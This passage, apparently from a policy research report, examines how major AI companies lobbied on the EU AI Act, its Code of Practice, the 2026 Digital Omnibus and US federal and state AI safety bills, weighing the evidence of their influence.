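The exemption changed several times after that. The Parliament's version let a company notify the authorities that it considered its system harmless. Microsoft supported the opt-out but wanted to give authorities the assessment only if they asked. In the trilogues, the Commission proposed a filter with three conditions. The negotiators agreed on the principle in late October 2023, although the Parliament's lawyers had warned that companies would have too much freedom to classify themselves. Lobbying may have affected these later versions,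 but the exemption did not originate with OpenAI's paper.

Microsoft and Google also had mixed results. The Act requires the summary of training content that both had wanted to remove, and Google failed to stop the special tier for the most capable models. Microsoft had wanted the model rules to apply only to that tier, but the basic duties cover smaller models too. The Act requires providers to document a model's energy consumption, which is closer to Microsoft's request than to the broader reporting the Parliament wanted. Microsoft also got its way on testing. Providers must test the most capable models, but the Act does not require them to use independent experts.

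### What would prove influence

A company can ask for a change that lawmakers would have made anyway. Evidence of influence would include wording that lawmakers copied from a company's paper, a change that followed the request and had no other obvious source, or an official's statement that the company had persuaded them. Each has weaknesses. For example, lawmakers may copy a phrase because it expresses what they had already decided, and an official may not know why a minister changed position. But all three together would make a strong case.

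The Council did not adopt OpenAI's wording for the company's central request. OpenAI sent the Council a replacement for the paragraph that removed the opt-out when a provider had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse, but the Council kept the paragraph word for word in its December 2022 position. The Council softened the next paragraph, changing the requirement from "all necessary measures" against misuse to "all necessary and proportionate measures". This was closer to the "reasonable mitigation measures" in OpenAI's draft, but "proportionate" is a standard term in EU law, so the Council could have chosen it without OpenAI's draft.

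The timing suggests influence more strongly for the amendment on realistic text, which came from two committees of the Parliament and was gone by June 2023. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But OpenAI had sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, not to the Parliament. In March 2023, six months after the paper, the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed a similar rule, so if OpenAI had influenced the Parliament by then, it had not persuaded them.

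OpenAI may have had more effect in person. Members of the Parliament registered four meetings with the company in March 2023, four with Google and four with Microsoft. Within three months the Parliament had dropped the idea of treating these systems as high-risk by default, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked. The timing fits that conclusion, but the proposal also had opponents inside the Parliament who could have defeated it without OpenAI's help. Voss, for example, said that it would make many activities high-risk "that are not risky at all".

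Officials' accounts provide little further evidence that lobbying changed the Act. Perrigo's unnamed Commission source remembered OpenAI's fear of overregulation but did not say that anyone had changed the text because of it. Chander and Leufer are experts on the Act, but they compared the documents without having taken part in the decisions. The clearest link between a company's interests and a government's position is in Mistral's case, because governments named the company as a reason for their objections. Even there, it is hard to separate the effect of Mistral's lobbying from that of the French government's existing wish for a national AI industry.

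Many groups made the same requests, which makes it even harder to credit one company. The US government's non-paper of October 2022 opposed high-risk duties for all makers of general-purpose systems and welcomed the Czech work on "purely accessory" output. BusinessEurope, which represents employers' federations, complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". If the Council had followed this advice, nobody could have told from the text alone whether OpenAI, Google, the US government or European industry had convinced it. Lobbying could still have mattered, since many groups asking for the same thing may have more influence than one.

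Not every apparent victory pleased the industry. In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the lobbying had "generated the desired results", because the Council and the Parliament had postponed the question of general-purpose AI. But Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, had rejected the Council's plan to leave the requirements to implementing acts, arguing that the consequences for companies were too serious to take the decision out of the legislative process. Although large companies had not asked for the delay in public, they may have welcomed it because it gave them more time to lobby.

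ChatGPT's popularity explains the duties the companies gained in 2023 better than lobbying does. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that it surprised EU legislators. Lawmakers had been discussing what a customer might build with GPT-3, but now millions of people were using ChatGPT directly for almost anything. This strengthened the case for regulating the model itself and weakened Google's position. It may also have helped OpenAI indirectly, because once lawmakers had separate rules for models, they had less need to stretch the high-risk category to cover them.

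Some of the best evidence for influence concerns Microsoft's request to remove the references to independent experts, which was specific, came during the final negotiations and matches the result. However, the US government had also asked to weaken those references, and the negotiators replaced the Parliament's article on foundation models, which contained them, with new provisions. The papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from Sweden don't show what governments did with the material Microsoft sent them. To find out who removed the references, researchers would need the trilogue drafts with each institution's comments, or a negotiator willing to explain the decision.

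## What did the firms seek when the EU wrote and revised the detailed rules?

After the AI Act became law, Google and Microsoft privately asked for discrimination to be taken off the list of risks that makers of AI models must always assess, and objected to checks on copyrighted training data. The experts writing the detailed rules weakened both points in their next draft. Technology companies also wanted simpler digital rules in general, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties by a year or more. OpenAI had publicly welcomed the plan, so its public statements on that subject were closer to what companies lobbied for.

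### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The final Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright law and, for the most advanced models, reduce systemic risks, but it says little about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the steps in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others must still obey the Act and show that their own methods work equally well (Nemitz and Oueslati, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

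The Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts led four working groups and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues wrote that the Commission's AI Office had chosen the experts partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests. They finished that draft five weeks after the first and warned that any part of it might still change.

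Companies that make models had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that 15 of the invited companies, nearly half, were from the US, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend and, according to the investigation's sources, never got the minutes they had been promised. In their own meetings, they had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and could not unmute themselves to speak. Campaign groups got one workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, recalled that the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

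At a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders" in the drafting process. The other stakeholders did outnumber the developers, but they did not have greater access to the experts.

A Commission spokesperson told Euronews that nobody had enjoyed "structural favouring" and that the same channels had been open to everyone (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Code's second draft, in which the experts listed "provider workshops" as a key feature of the process. There were good reasons for such workshops, since model makers know how they test their models and would have to follow the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil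 society.

In June 2025, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, of the non-profit The Future Society, made the more serious charge that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, those companies could ask for changes to wording that the other participants had not seen.

The two campaign groups also objected to the three consultants that supported the AI Office. Wavestone, a French firm, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of Google and Microsoft. CEPS, a think tank, had Google and Microsoft among its corporate members. The groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). But insiders told the groups that the consultants organised meetings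 and summarised comments, and nobody has shown that they changed the text. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

### Discrimination becomes an optional risk

The second draft named five risks that makers of the most advanced models would always have to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, the loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". For the last, the experts gave the example of a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products built with it. If dozens of recruitment firms rented a language model that marks down CVs with gaps for childcare, that model would fit the description.

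In confidential papers sent to member states' governments, Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw the papers and report that both used identical wording. The two groups conclude that the companies coordinated their positions. That is likely, though both companies could have copied the passage from a trade association.

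The third draft put discrimination on the optional list, so a maker would have to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. The final Code names the other four risks as mandatory, but not discrimination.

The experts' legal argument for the change was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. They also wrote that other parts of the Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection law, were better suited to these risks.

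The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, answered both arguments in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It cited research in which larger language models were more prejudiced against African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. If that holds generally, some discrimination does come from greater capability. CDT also pointed out that most of the Act's protections against discrimination apply to finished systems, not the models inside them. The third draft required model makers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share this with the companies that build on their models. A recruitment firm would therefore have to find the bias in its CV tool without knowing what the model's maker had already found.

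This is better evidence of influence than most of what is known about the Act itself, because the request was specific, it came while the experts were revising the text, and they made the requested change in the next draft. However, the second draft already listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" among the criteria for choosing risks, so the experts could have noticed the inconsistency without Google or Microsoft pointing it out.

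The request is consistent with Smith's Senate testimony, in which he relied on existing laws to address discrimination by banks. But the testimony concerned banks, which control their own lending decisions, while the second draft dealt with the company whose model many banks might use.

### Lighter copyright checks

Copyright was the most contested subject. A person at a non-profit who followed the drafting told the two campaign groups that companies' resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

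EU law allows companies to copy and extract data from works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved that right. Website owners often reserve it in a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) should skip. Model makers also get datasets from other companies and may not know how those companies collected them. Google and Microsoft complained that the proposed copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and reverse the burden of proof.

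The table compares the second draft with the third, for which Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) led the work on copyright.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets from other companies | Seek assurances that they comply with copyright law, consider whether these are plausible and, if they are insufficient, check random samples | Make reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers that collected the data obeyed robots.txt |
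| Models that memorise protected works | Make best efforts to prevent it | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |
| Summary of the copyright policy | Publish it | Encouraged to publish it |
| Paywalls | Make reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access | Do not circumvent them |

The first change matters most. Suppose a model maker obtains a million digitised books from another company. Under the second draft, it would have had to ask whether the books were lawfully copied and, if it got no good answer, look at a sample. Under the third, it could have asked about crawlers or read the supplier's website, and done nothing more. The final Code has no such measure, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The European Parliament's research service counts five copyright measures in the final text (EPRS, 2025), while the third draft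 had six.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe this change correctly, but they incorrectly write that reasonable efforts replaced a prohibition on "copyright infringing uses of the model". The third draft still required makers to prohibit such uses in their terms, except for open-source models. The experts had softened a separate commitment on memorised works.

Some measures also became stricter. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for wider public access to culture, criticised much of the third draft but called the new rule on paywalls a significant improvement. Earlier wording required only that model makers make reasonable efforts to avoid piracy sites, whereas the final Code requires them to exclude such sites. CDT welcomed the third draft's stronger requirement for independent outside assessments of the most advanced models, starting before release. This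 requirement ran counter to Microsoft's 2023 effort to keep independent experts out of the Act.

The US government also pressed for weaker rules. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that regulation could "kill" AI, and Fortune reported in March that lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared the Commission was giving in to the US government as well as to the companies. The US mission to the EU later sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, which became known only in April. The letter is therefore unlikely to explain the third draft, though it may have affected the final one.

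### What a signature shows

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. A day later, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not yet decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. By 30 July, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral had committed to signing. Amazon also signed, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to comply with the transparency and copyright rules in other ways.

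Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company wants regulation. The Act's duties applied from August 2025 whether or not a company signed, and the Code offered a simpler way to meet them. The signatories also had a say in the text. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission judged the Code's success by whether companies signed, which made refusing to sign a useful threat. Google had cast doubt on its participation during the drafting. A civil society representative told the two campaign groups that the Commission did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

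Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could have given the Code general validity in the EU, perhaps in a stricter version, without any signatures. The threat not to sign worked only as long as the Commission preferred a voluntary agreement.

Signing still commits makers of the most advanced models to the chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. They must carry out a full assessment of systemic risks before release, report to the AI Office, and estimate when they will have models that reach the next level of risk. The experts called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world but admitted to "difficult trade-offs". They expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

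Meta's refusal to sign is also poor evidence about the final text. In early 2025, months before that text existed, its chief lobbyist said Meta would not sign without significant changes. A company might refuse because it opposes the rules, or because it would rather argue with the Commission about the Act itself than follow a detailed code.

The researchers Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón compared the Act, the Code and the Commission's earlier ethics guidelines. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, their August 2026 study found that technology companies have a growing role in implementing the rules meant for them, and they warned of regulatory capture. The Code supports part of that argument, since the companies helped define what compliance means. But it also includes outside assessments and bans on using piracy sites, which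 the companies would probably have left out if they had fully controlled the process.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act and to laws on data protection, online privacy and data sharing. On 29 June 2026 the Council gave final approval to the part on AI, which entered into force on 27 July as Regulation 2026/1744 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). That was six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to apply.

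The amendments delay these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as surgical robots, the delay is 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Applicants ranked by a CV tool will wait until December 2027 for protection that was due in August 2026.

The EU tightened some parts of the Act while loosening others. It added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. Both bans start on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office also gained a larger role in enforcement. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that nothing already in force was rolled back. The duties on model makers, which had applied since August 2025, therefore remained.

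OpenAI, Google and Microsoft therefore gained more as sellers of finished products and suppliers to other companies than as model makers. Microsoft, for instance, owns LinkedIn, which sells recruiting software. A delay to the rules for hiring tools also helps every customer that builds such a tool on a model it pays to use, and may encourage more customers to build them.

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the Omnibus was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies and their associations. They called it an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights and said the Commission had adopted the industry's main messages. SOMO, a Dutch research group that is also critical of big technology companies, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that the companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average in the first half of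 2025. AI was the most common subject.

These meetings gave the companies many chances to make their case, but do not show that the companies wrote the Commission's proposal. Late technical standards were another reason for a delay, since companies were supposed to use them to show that their high-risk systems complied. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission originally wanted the duties to start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Under the adopted law, the duties start on those two dates even if the standards are ready earlier. SOMO complains that industry often dominates the bodies that write such standards, but does not show that companies caused the delay.

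The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited Google, Microsoft, Meta and several trade associations to reply to the January analysis. Its page, *EU: NGOs accuse technology companies*, lists no response from Google, Microsoft or Meta. CCIA, an association whose members include Google and Meta, declined to comment. Apple, TikTok, DigitalEurope and others rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, but in response to a second report, on a planned consumer law called the Digital Fairness Act. DigitalEurope's rejection may also cover the Omnibus, because it had been invited to answer both reports and the Centre published joint replies. Not responding doesn't amount to admitting the claims, since a company may see little point in debating a campaign group. But it leaves outsiders without Google's or Microsoft's own account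 of what they asked for.

### What remains private when companies ask openly for lighter rules

OpenAI publicly stated its view of the Omnibus in its *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (January 2026), writing that "simplification efforts like the Omnibus agenda are essential". It argued that overlapping requirements and legal uncertainty could divert resources from safety, and asked the EU to spend a year aligning the definitions and thresholds in its digital laws. It also wanted any new law to address a clearly identified gap. The blueprint refers readers to OpenAI's reply to the Commission's consultation on simplification, which is also public.

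The argument about overlap is reasonable, but it is a better reason to merge duplicate requirements than to postpone them. A single form would spare companies from documenting the same system twice under two laws, which another 16 months would not do.

OpenAI also mentioned only some of the beneficiaries of the later deadlines. Christopher Lehane, its head of global affairs, welcomed the Commission's steps to ease timelines "for local players that want to compete on the world stage". The later deadlines apply to American companies as well as European ones. They could help OpenAI itself, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot would count as high-risk if its provider promoted it for almost any use.

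In the blueprint, OpenAI sought lighter rules in some areas, but it also wanted policymakers to require evidence of "real-world protections", including tools against child sexual abuse material, and a framework for age-appropriate services. It noted that it was the first US developer to sign the Code. Supporting the Omnibus was consistent with signing the Code, because the Omnibus left the duties on models in place.

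The companies' complaints about the Code were also partly public. Meta said the Code's requirements went beyond the Act, and Google criticised the Code in early 2025. Their criticism matched the general argument in Google's and Microsoft's confidential papers. It sounded like a point about legal drafting, and few readers would have guessed that the argument included a request to make the assessment of large-scale discrimination optional. Job applicants and the groups that represent them had an obvious interest in that request, but they learned of it only after the experts had published the third draft.

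OpenAI's public position had also changed since 2023, when Altman called for licensing. The 2026 blueprint does not mention that call. OpenAI said publicly in the blueprint that it wanted the EU to simplify its rules, whereas in 2022 it had made its detailed requests to the EU in an unpublished paper.

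## What did the firms do when US bills were on the table?

OpenAI has supported state laws that bind it, but neither it nor Microsoft is known to have worked to pass the licensing law that each endorsed in 2023. In early 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to protect AI companies from state laws, without proposing binding federal rules to replace them. By September 2026 it wanted Congress to make safety rules mandatory. Anthropic, which makes Claude, backed a state bill stricter than OpenAI would accept, but also circulated a federal draft that safety campaigners considered weak. Google proposed an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary reviews, and Meta spent company money on state elections.

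The question for every firm is whether it supported a specific, legally binding text that would have covered the firm itself. The firms have had several such texts to choose from since 2023.

### What became of the licensing idea

Congress has not passed a licensing law for AI developers, and the framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023 never took effect. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported in the summer of 2026 that Congress had failed to pass any comprehensive AI safety law despite years of attempts by both parties. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

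Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China, where he testified alongside Smith of Microsoft and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reports that Altman now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be disastrous. He mainly asked for more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers. Goldman noted that he barely referred to AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023.

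The setting explains some of the change. The senators had called the hearing to discuss how to stay ahead of China, and Cruz asked a leading question. But by May 2025 OpenAI had released several models more capable than GPT-4. Altman had wanted such models to require licences in 2023, and he no longer asked for licensing.

In June 2026 the government introduced a kind of licensing anyway, without a law. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) summarises what executives told Politico about it. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for a 30-day review before release. Ten days later the White House put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It then pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. One anonymous executive called the result "a de facto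 European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, said the industry needed a formal process.

These complaints are consistent with the 2023 testimony. Altman and Smith had asked for licensing under a law, but at the end of June the government still had not explained why it was blocking Fable 5. The episode also made a law more attractive to the companies, because they already faced the delays of licensing without published rules to follow. Altman was more positive once OpenAI could release the model widely. He told CNBC it had been "a very productive process", Axios reports.

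### Preemption, first without federal rules and then with them

While Congress debated, the states wrote their own laws. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that December. He said that every large AI company had hated California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, that he had personally drafted alternative structures for it, and that he had telephoned the governor, who vetoed it in 2024. The bill's narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 with Anthropic's support. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported.

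Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would spare companies from following different rules in each state. OpenAI asked for it in March 2025, in a filing for the AI Action Plan that the White House was preparing. In an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI's Chris Lehane said companies could voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, review their models. In return, the government could give them "liability protections including preemption" of state rules.

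Under this proposal, OpenAI would have exchanged binding state duties for a voluntary federal review. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, said the proposal confused him. Federal law often overrides state law, but OpenAI had not suggested a national framework to replace the laws it wanted to remove. Ball later wrote the Action Plan as a Trump administration official and joined OpenAI in July 2026. In its filing for the Action Plan, Google also supported federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI models.

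The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

The main proposals of 2026 combined preemption of state laws with federal duties. On 4 June Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

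Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Large developers would have to publish information about their models, hire independent auditors and report incidents, and their duties would increase with company size. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

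In May 2026 Lehane told Bordelon about a plan he called "reverse federalism" (*The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, 2026). OpenAI would lobby large states to pass matching laws that together formed "a national standard", which Congress could later adopt. Bordelon presents the plan as a fallback, because the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing. OpenAI had asked for protection from state laws in 2025 and was helping to shape them a year later, but both times it wanted one set of rules across the country.

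Anthropic set the strictest published conditions for federal preemption of state law. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic argued, Congress should override state rules only on the functions it had chosen to regulate, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour.

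### Whose money went to the political committees

AI companies and their executives also funded election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The best known is Leading the Future, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025. It announced more than $100 million in funding and supports candidates who prefer light national rules to separate state ones.

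Brockman's contribution was personal, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* also distinguishes his money from the company's. OpenAI is therefore not responsible for the contribution as it is for a filing, though politicians may find it hard to treat the president of OpenAI as a private citizen. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Brockman was helping to pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI now says it supported.

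In 2025 Meta used company money to set up two committees to support candidates who favour the AI industry, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for races in other states. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million of its own money to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Amodei later described this kind of spending as a way to counter Leading the Future, according to 凤凰网.

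These gifts cost more than testimony, so they are some evidence of what the donors want. They are still weak evidence of a donor's view of any particular law, because a candidate who wins with a company's help may later vote on dozens of AI bills. Meta's spending is consistent with opposition to state regulation of AI, but it does not show which federal rules Meta would accept.

### The plans of summer 2026

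Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all published plans for regulating frontier AI within about five weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Google's to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Altman's to the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three wanted outside testing of frontier models before public release, and they differed mainly over whether the government should make the final decision.

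| Firm | Who would oversee the tests? | Could the overseer stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A federal agency, using reports from independent evaluators | Yes, either directly or by going to court |
| Google | A standards body that the industry funds and the government supervises | Not at first, though reviews could later become a condition of selling a model |
| OpenAI | States first, then a federal testing centre | No, under its federal blueprint |

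Among the firms' plans, Anthropic's would impose the most on the company that proposed it. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models.

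Anthropic was less definite about the power to block a model. Amodei's essay *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) argues for an agency like the FAA and for blocking or reversing the release of dangerous models. Axios took this to mean that the agency could block releases immediately, from its first day. But Anthropic's framework described "a range of options", one of which would require the agency to sue and wait for a court to rule. It added that policymakers might start with a lighter version. A reader of the essay could reasonably expect a stronger regulator than Anthropic had committed to supporting.

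Hassabis's plan would create a body like FINRA, which stockbrokers fund and a federal agency supervises. Its reviews before release would be voluntary at first. This is more than Google wanted in 2023, when it opposed a new agency, but a company could ignore the body until someone made the reviews compulsory. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised the plan, but their praise doesn't commit their companies to it, and Microsoft is not known to have put forward a comparable text.

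Meta was not part of this agreement. Axios heard that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was working on a memo, but Meta had no plan of its own when Axios compared the other three companies' plans. Election spending remained Meta's most visible contribution to the debate.

On 29 September, the companies then signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments have no legal force, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they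 know those standards. The accord may still change what the companies do, and Meta's participation is notable because it refused to sign the European Code of Practice. But signing the accord does not count as support for binding rules, because a company can abandon its commitments without breaking the law.

### The Massachusetts evaluation bill

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added stricter rules for frontier AI to an economic development bill. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would need an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The results would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that fines could reach $3 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying legislators over the final text.

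Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected that the bill's reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the dangers lawmakers feared. It wanted other states to copy Illinois, which requires an annual outside audit. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, that inconsistent rules would cause confusion without making anyone safer. The headline of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* indicates that Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the bill.

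The two states' rules differ in what is checked as well as how often. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework and made the disclosures the law requires, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The Massachusetts evaluators would judge for themselves whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

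The comparison supports OpenAI's complaint about cost, but it also shows why legislators wanted the second kind of check, since an inspector who looks only at the lights and wipers will not find a cracked engine block. OpenAI's warning about delays is harder to assess. The bill would not let the state hold back a model because of what evaluators found, so any delay would have to come from the evaluation itself or from a company's reaction to the results.

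In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI had supported. The bill does require an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, but it also requires evaluations every 120 days, which OpenAI had criticised three weeks earlier. Lehane's sentence left out the evaluations, which made the disagreement easy to miss. Elsewhere in the post, he explained that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, because federal officials could set consistent standards for the assessors and protect sensitive information. That is a coherent reason to oppose the state version, provided that OpenAI supports a federal one.

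The bill may not become law. The Massachusetts House passed its own version, without the AI rules, by 148 votes to 2, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a common text since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the bill will lapse if they don't finish by 5 January 2027. The senator who sponsored the AI rules is one of the negotiators, but another, the House budget chief, said in early December that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills under negotiation.

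### What OpenAI endorsed in September

Lehane's September post contains OpenAI's most direct request for regulation since 2023. He asked for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The rules would apply to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models, including OpenAI. He wanted shared testing requirements, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident-reporting rules.

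He also announced support for four California bills. OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and he explained that the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. The bills place their main duties on different people:

- SB 813 would create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.
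- SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use.
- AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, screen their orders.

The third bill could directly cover OpenAI's own products. The first two concern the people who would check AI companies, and the fourth concerns the biotechnology industry. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could affect only whether the governor signed them. Endorsing them before the vote would have been riskier for the company, because it could have helped pass a bill that might otherwise have failed.

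OpenAI says it supported laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Lehane did not say when it began to back each of them or what changes it had asked for first. According to Bordelon, the company was lobbying for safety laws that the industry could accept. Still, these laws are binding on OpenAI, and it openly asked other states to adopt the same safeguards. By supporting specific legislation, it has gone further than Altman did in 2023, though the rules it supports are weaker. Under the Illinois law, a company that fails an audit does not lose a licence to operate.

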